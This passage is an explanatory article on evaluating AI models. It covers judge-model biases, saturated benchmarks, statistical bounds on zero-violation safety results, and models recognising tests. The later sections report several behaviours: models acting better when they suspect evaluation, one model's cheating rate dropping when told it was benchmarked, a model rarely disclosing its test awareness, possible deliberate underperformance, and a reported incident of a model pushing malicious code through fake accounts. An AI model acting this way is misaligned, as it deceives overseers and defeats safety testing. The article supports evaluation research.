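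By comparison, the judge in the transcript study cost $55 to $105 for each six-month period, not counting the cost of running the models. In coding and cybersecurity, about $6 was enough to beat the baseline. The CORE-Bench study took much more human work because people had to inspect failures, repair tasks and carry out 50 reproduction sessions.

Outsiders also need the transcripts, but developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning. In the transcript study, removing the reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the judge's error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, the judge beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that testers also record the grader's input, marking rules and decision. Without these records,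 a reader can't tell whether an answer was bad or was marked incorrectly.

Judges also make errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several known biases, including preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own outputs, and a tendency to overlook faulty steps when the final answer is right. This tendency is especially serious here because every transcript in a saturated set ends in a right answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion, even when the image, question and answer stayed the same.

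A judge model can also exaggerate a small difference, so its ranking may show a clear winner where people are almost evenly divided. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models to stories by other models 55.2% of the time, but a judge model chose the reasoning models' stories in 59 of 60 pairs.

It makes sense to keep the old test for choosing between agents that can all do a job. The CORE-Bench results on cost and scaffolds would help a buyer more than a new test that every agent fails. But there is still no good substitute for harder items when measuring how far the best models have advanced. Even the transcript method depends on them, because the judge's preferences can't be converted into units of ability until someone has measured the reference models on items they don't all solve.

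Those reference models also have to be recent. When the researchers predicted the science abilities of early 2026 models, the squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Testers who want to keep using an old benchmark therefore need a small supply of new, harder items and must run each generation of models on both the benchmark and the new items.

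## What does a perfect result on a safety test establish?

Developers also test models for safety before releasing them, and a perfect result can be good or bad news depending on what the test measures. Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research, so a perfect score is a warning. Other tests measure how a model behaves, for example how often it complies with harmful requests. A perfect result on one of these means that the testers saw no violations.

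| | Dangerous-capability test | Behavior test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect result | The model completes every task | The model commits no violations |
| What it establishes | A lower bound: the model can do at least this much | An upper bound: the violation rate is probably below some figure |
| What it leaves open | How much more the model can do | Rarer violations, and behavior in conditions unlike the test |

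A developer hopes for a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a model that can't do an easier version of the dangerous work probably can't do the real work. Once the model completes every task, the developer can no longer make that argument. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the real work may be much harder than the test.

A single safety score that averaged both kinds of result would mean little, because a high score is bad on one and good on the other. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting a model's capabilities, its behavior and its developer's disclosures separately.

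### Tests that no longer rule out danger

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions. METR (2026) concluded that the tasks could not set an upper limit and that it would need to develop more hard tasks. So a test can stop being useful for ruling out danger even before a model gets a perfect score.

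METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models' abilities and a little information from Anthropic. It had also watched Mythos 5 work on a more open-ended research task, where the model chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information.

By September, METR relied mainly on what the developer told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speed contest has no top mark, so it can still show differences between models as they improve.

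In November, METR reported that Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but probably still couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the 5.1 and 5.2 summaries before METR approved the final text, so this evidence is less independent than a clear result on METR's own tasks would have been.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also draw on more than test scores. For AI research, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) cites internal measures of the pace of the company's own development, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling. Such a measure can't saturate, and it tracks the feared outcome directly. But outsiders can't easily check it, and the true speedup may be close to a doubling. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, METR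 had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk.

Anthropic distinguishes between models that could help make known biological weapons and models that could help make new ones. It put Opus 5.5 in the first group because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the second.

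Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report from this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because these scores are far below the maximum, the exercise can still support a reassuring conclusion, which a saturated set of questions can't. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't belong in the second group, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would put a model there.

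In September, models still scored differently on some cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests Anthropic reported, including one on the Firefox browser. Later that month, Opus 5.5 matched or beat both models on every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic based its reassurance about Opus 5.5 on a judgment of the model's work rather than a score. It saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack.

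These assessments fit a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the February 2026 version puts less emphasis on fixed capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment can use evidence that has no pass mark, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the developer's conclusion is wrong.

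### What zero violations can show

A short behavior test can easily miss a rare violation. In July 2026, Kaur examined eight sets of safety test items, including several that red teams use to try to make models misbehave. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers will produce none, if the prompts are independent.

| Number of prompts | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
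|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 (the largest of the eight) | almost 0% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 3,000 | almost 0% | 5.0% | 74.1% |

A model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts will get a perfect score on StrongREJECT 73% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5% and about 4,600 to bring it below 1%, but none of the eight sets is that large.

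Kaur does not conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. Seven of the eight sets have enough prompts to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1 in 100. A clean result also always gives an upper bound on the harm rate, calculated the same way as for a perfect score on any other test. With 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish this bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

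A clean result is most informative when harm is fairly common. Suppose we want to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely changes what we should believe.

A single harmful answer can be evidence for the safer model. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the 0.5% rate over the 1% rate. But at the lower pair of rates, one harmful answer is evidence for the more dangerous model.

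Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520, the chance is 23%. If a developer's new model has fewer violations than its old one on a test of that length, the difference may be due to chance.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one, so a failure gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and few developers report real ones. To measure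 them, testers would have to run the same campaign on reference models already known to be unsafe or safe.

### Conditions unlike the test

As with any benchmark, the upper bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Attackers don't write like ordinary users, so this may not be a fault. The benchmarks might resemble real attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

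Real requests also come in many languages. A model could refuse every harmful request in English and comply with the same requests in another language. It would get a perfect result on an English test no matter how many English prompts the testers added.

### Zeros without a denominator

Readers can't calculate a bound unless they know how many trials the testers ran. A reported rate of 0% from 10 prompts means little compared with the same rate from 10,000.

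How much a perfect safety result establishes depends on the number of trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a banking agent that committed no security violations in 20 trials without an attacker. Singh used the upper confidence limit, 16.8%, as the reference rate instead of zero. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, ran many office tasks eight times each. When an agent did no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for the damage rate still reached 36.9%. On another task, an agent caused damage in 4 of 16 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 75% of the time, and a set of eight runs would show none about 10% of the time.

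Kaur also looked at nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. The 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If a prompt counted as harmful when any of its five responses was harmful, then the share of harmful responses, which is the rate users would want to know, could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

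### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a model might behave better when it detects a test, in which case a perfect result would show only how it behaves under that condition.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but it also found that the models could distinguish tests from real use, which makes the first finding less reassuring.

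*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

For a stricter measure, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behavior and had a judge model score whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these percentages don't show whether suspecting a test made a model behave better, worse or just differently, or how large the effect was.

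In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one on 96% of 3,000 prompts, only the other 120 show how it behaves when it doesn't. If the testers see no violations, the highest plausible violation rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 prompts would normally give. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it.

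In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

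Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of the other tasks in peralice's benchmark. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so it may have cheated so rarely on the others partly because it recognized obvious traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they're being tested. In tests by the UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

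This uncertainty makes improvements hard to explain. Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being watched, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes good behavior weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't excuse bad behavior to the same extent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. On dangerous-capability tests, a model might deliberately do badly, which would make a low score less reassuring but can't explain a perfect score.

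### Why developers still use these tests

Developers treat clean results as one part of a larger argument. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behavior, where misalignment means having goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. It cites alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and how it trained these models. It argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The company also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

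Passing a test can be some evidence that a model is safe even if a badly misaligned model would often pass too. Suppose we start with a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a safe model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would pass 80% of the time because it usually recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4%. Most of the reassurance then has to come from other evidence, some of which may have the same weakness. For example, experience with earlier models is a less reliable guide if those models were worse at recognizing tests.

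Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that tests examining only a model's outputs are valuable for a first assessment before release, but that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects the results. It wants evaluators to have access to models' internal workings as well.

Evidence from outside the planned tests can also make a developer less confident. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.
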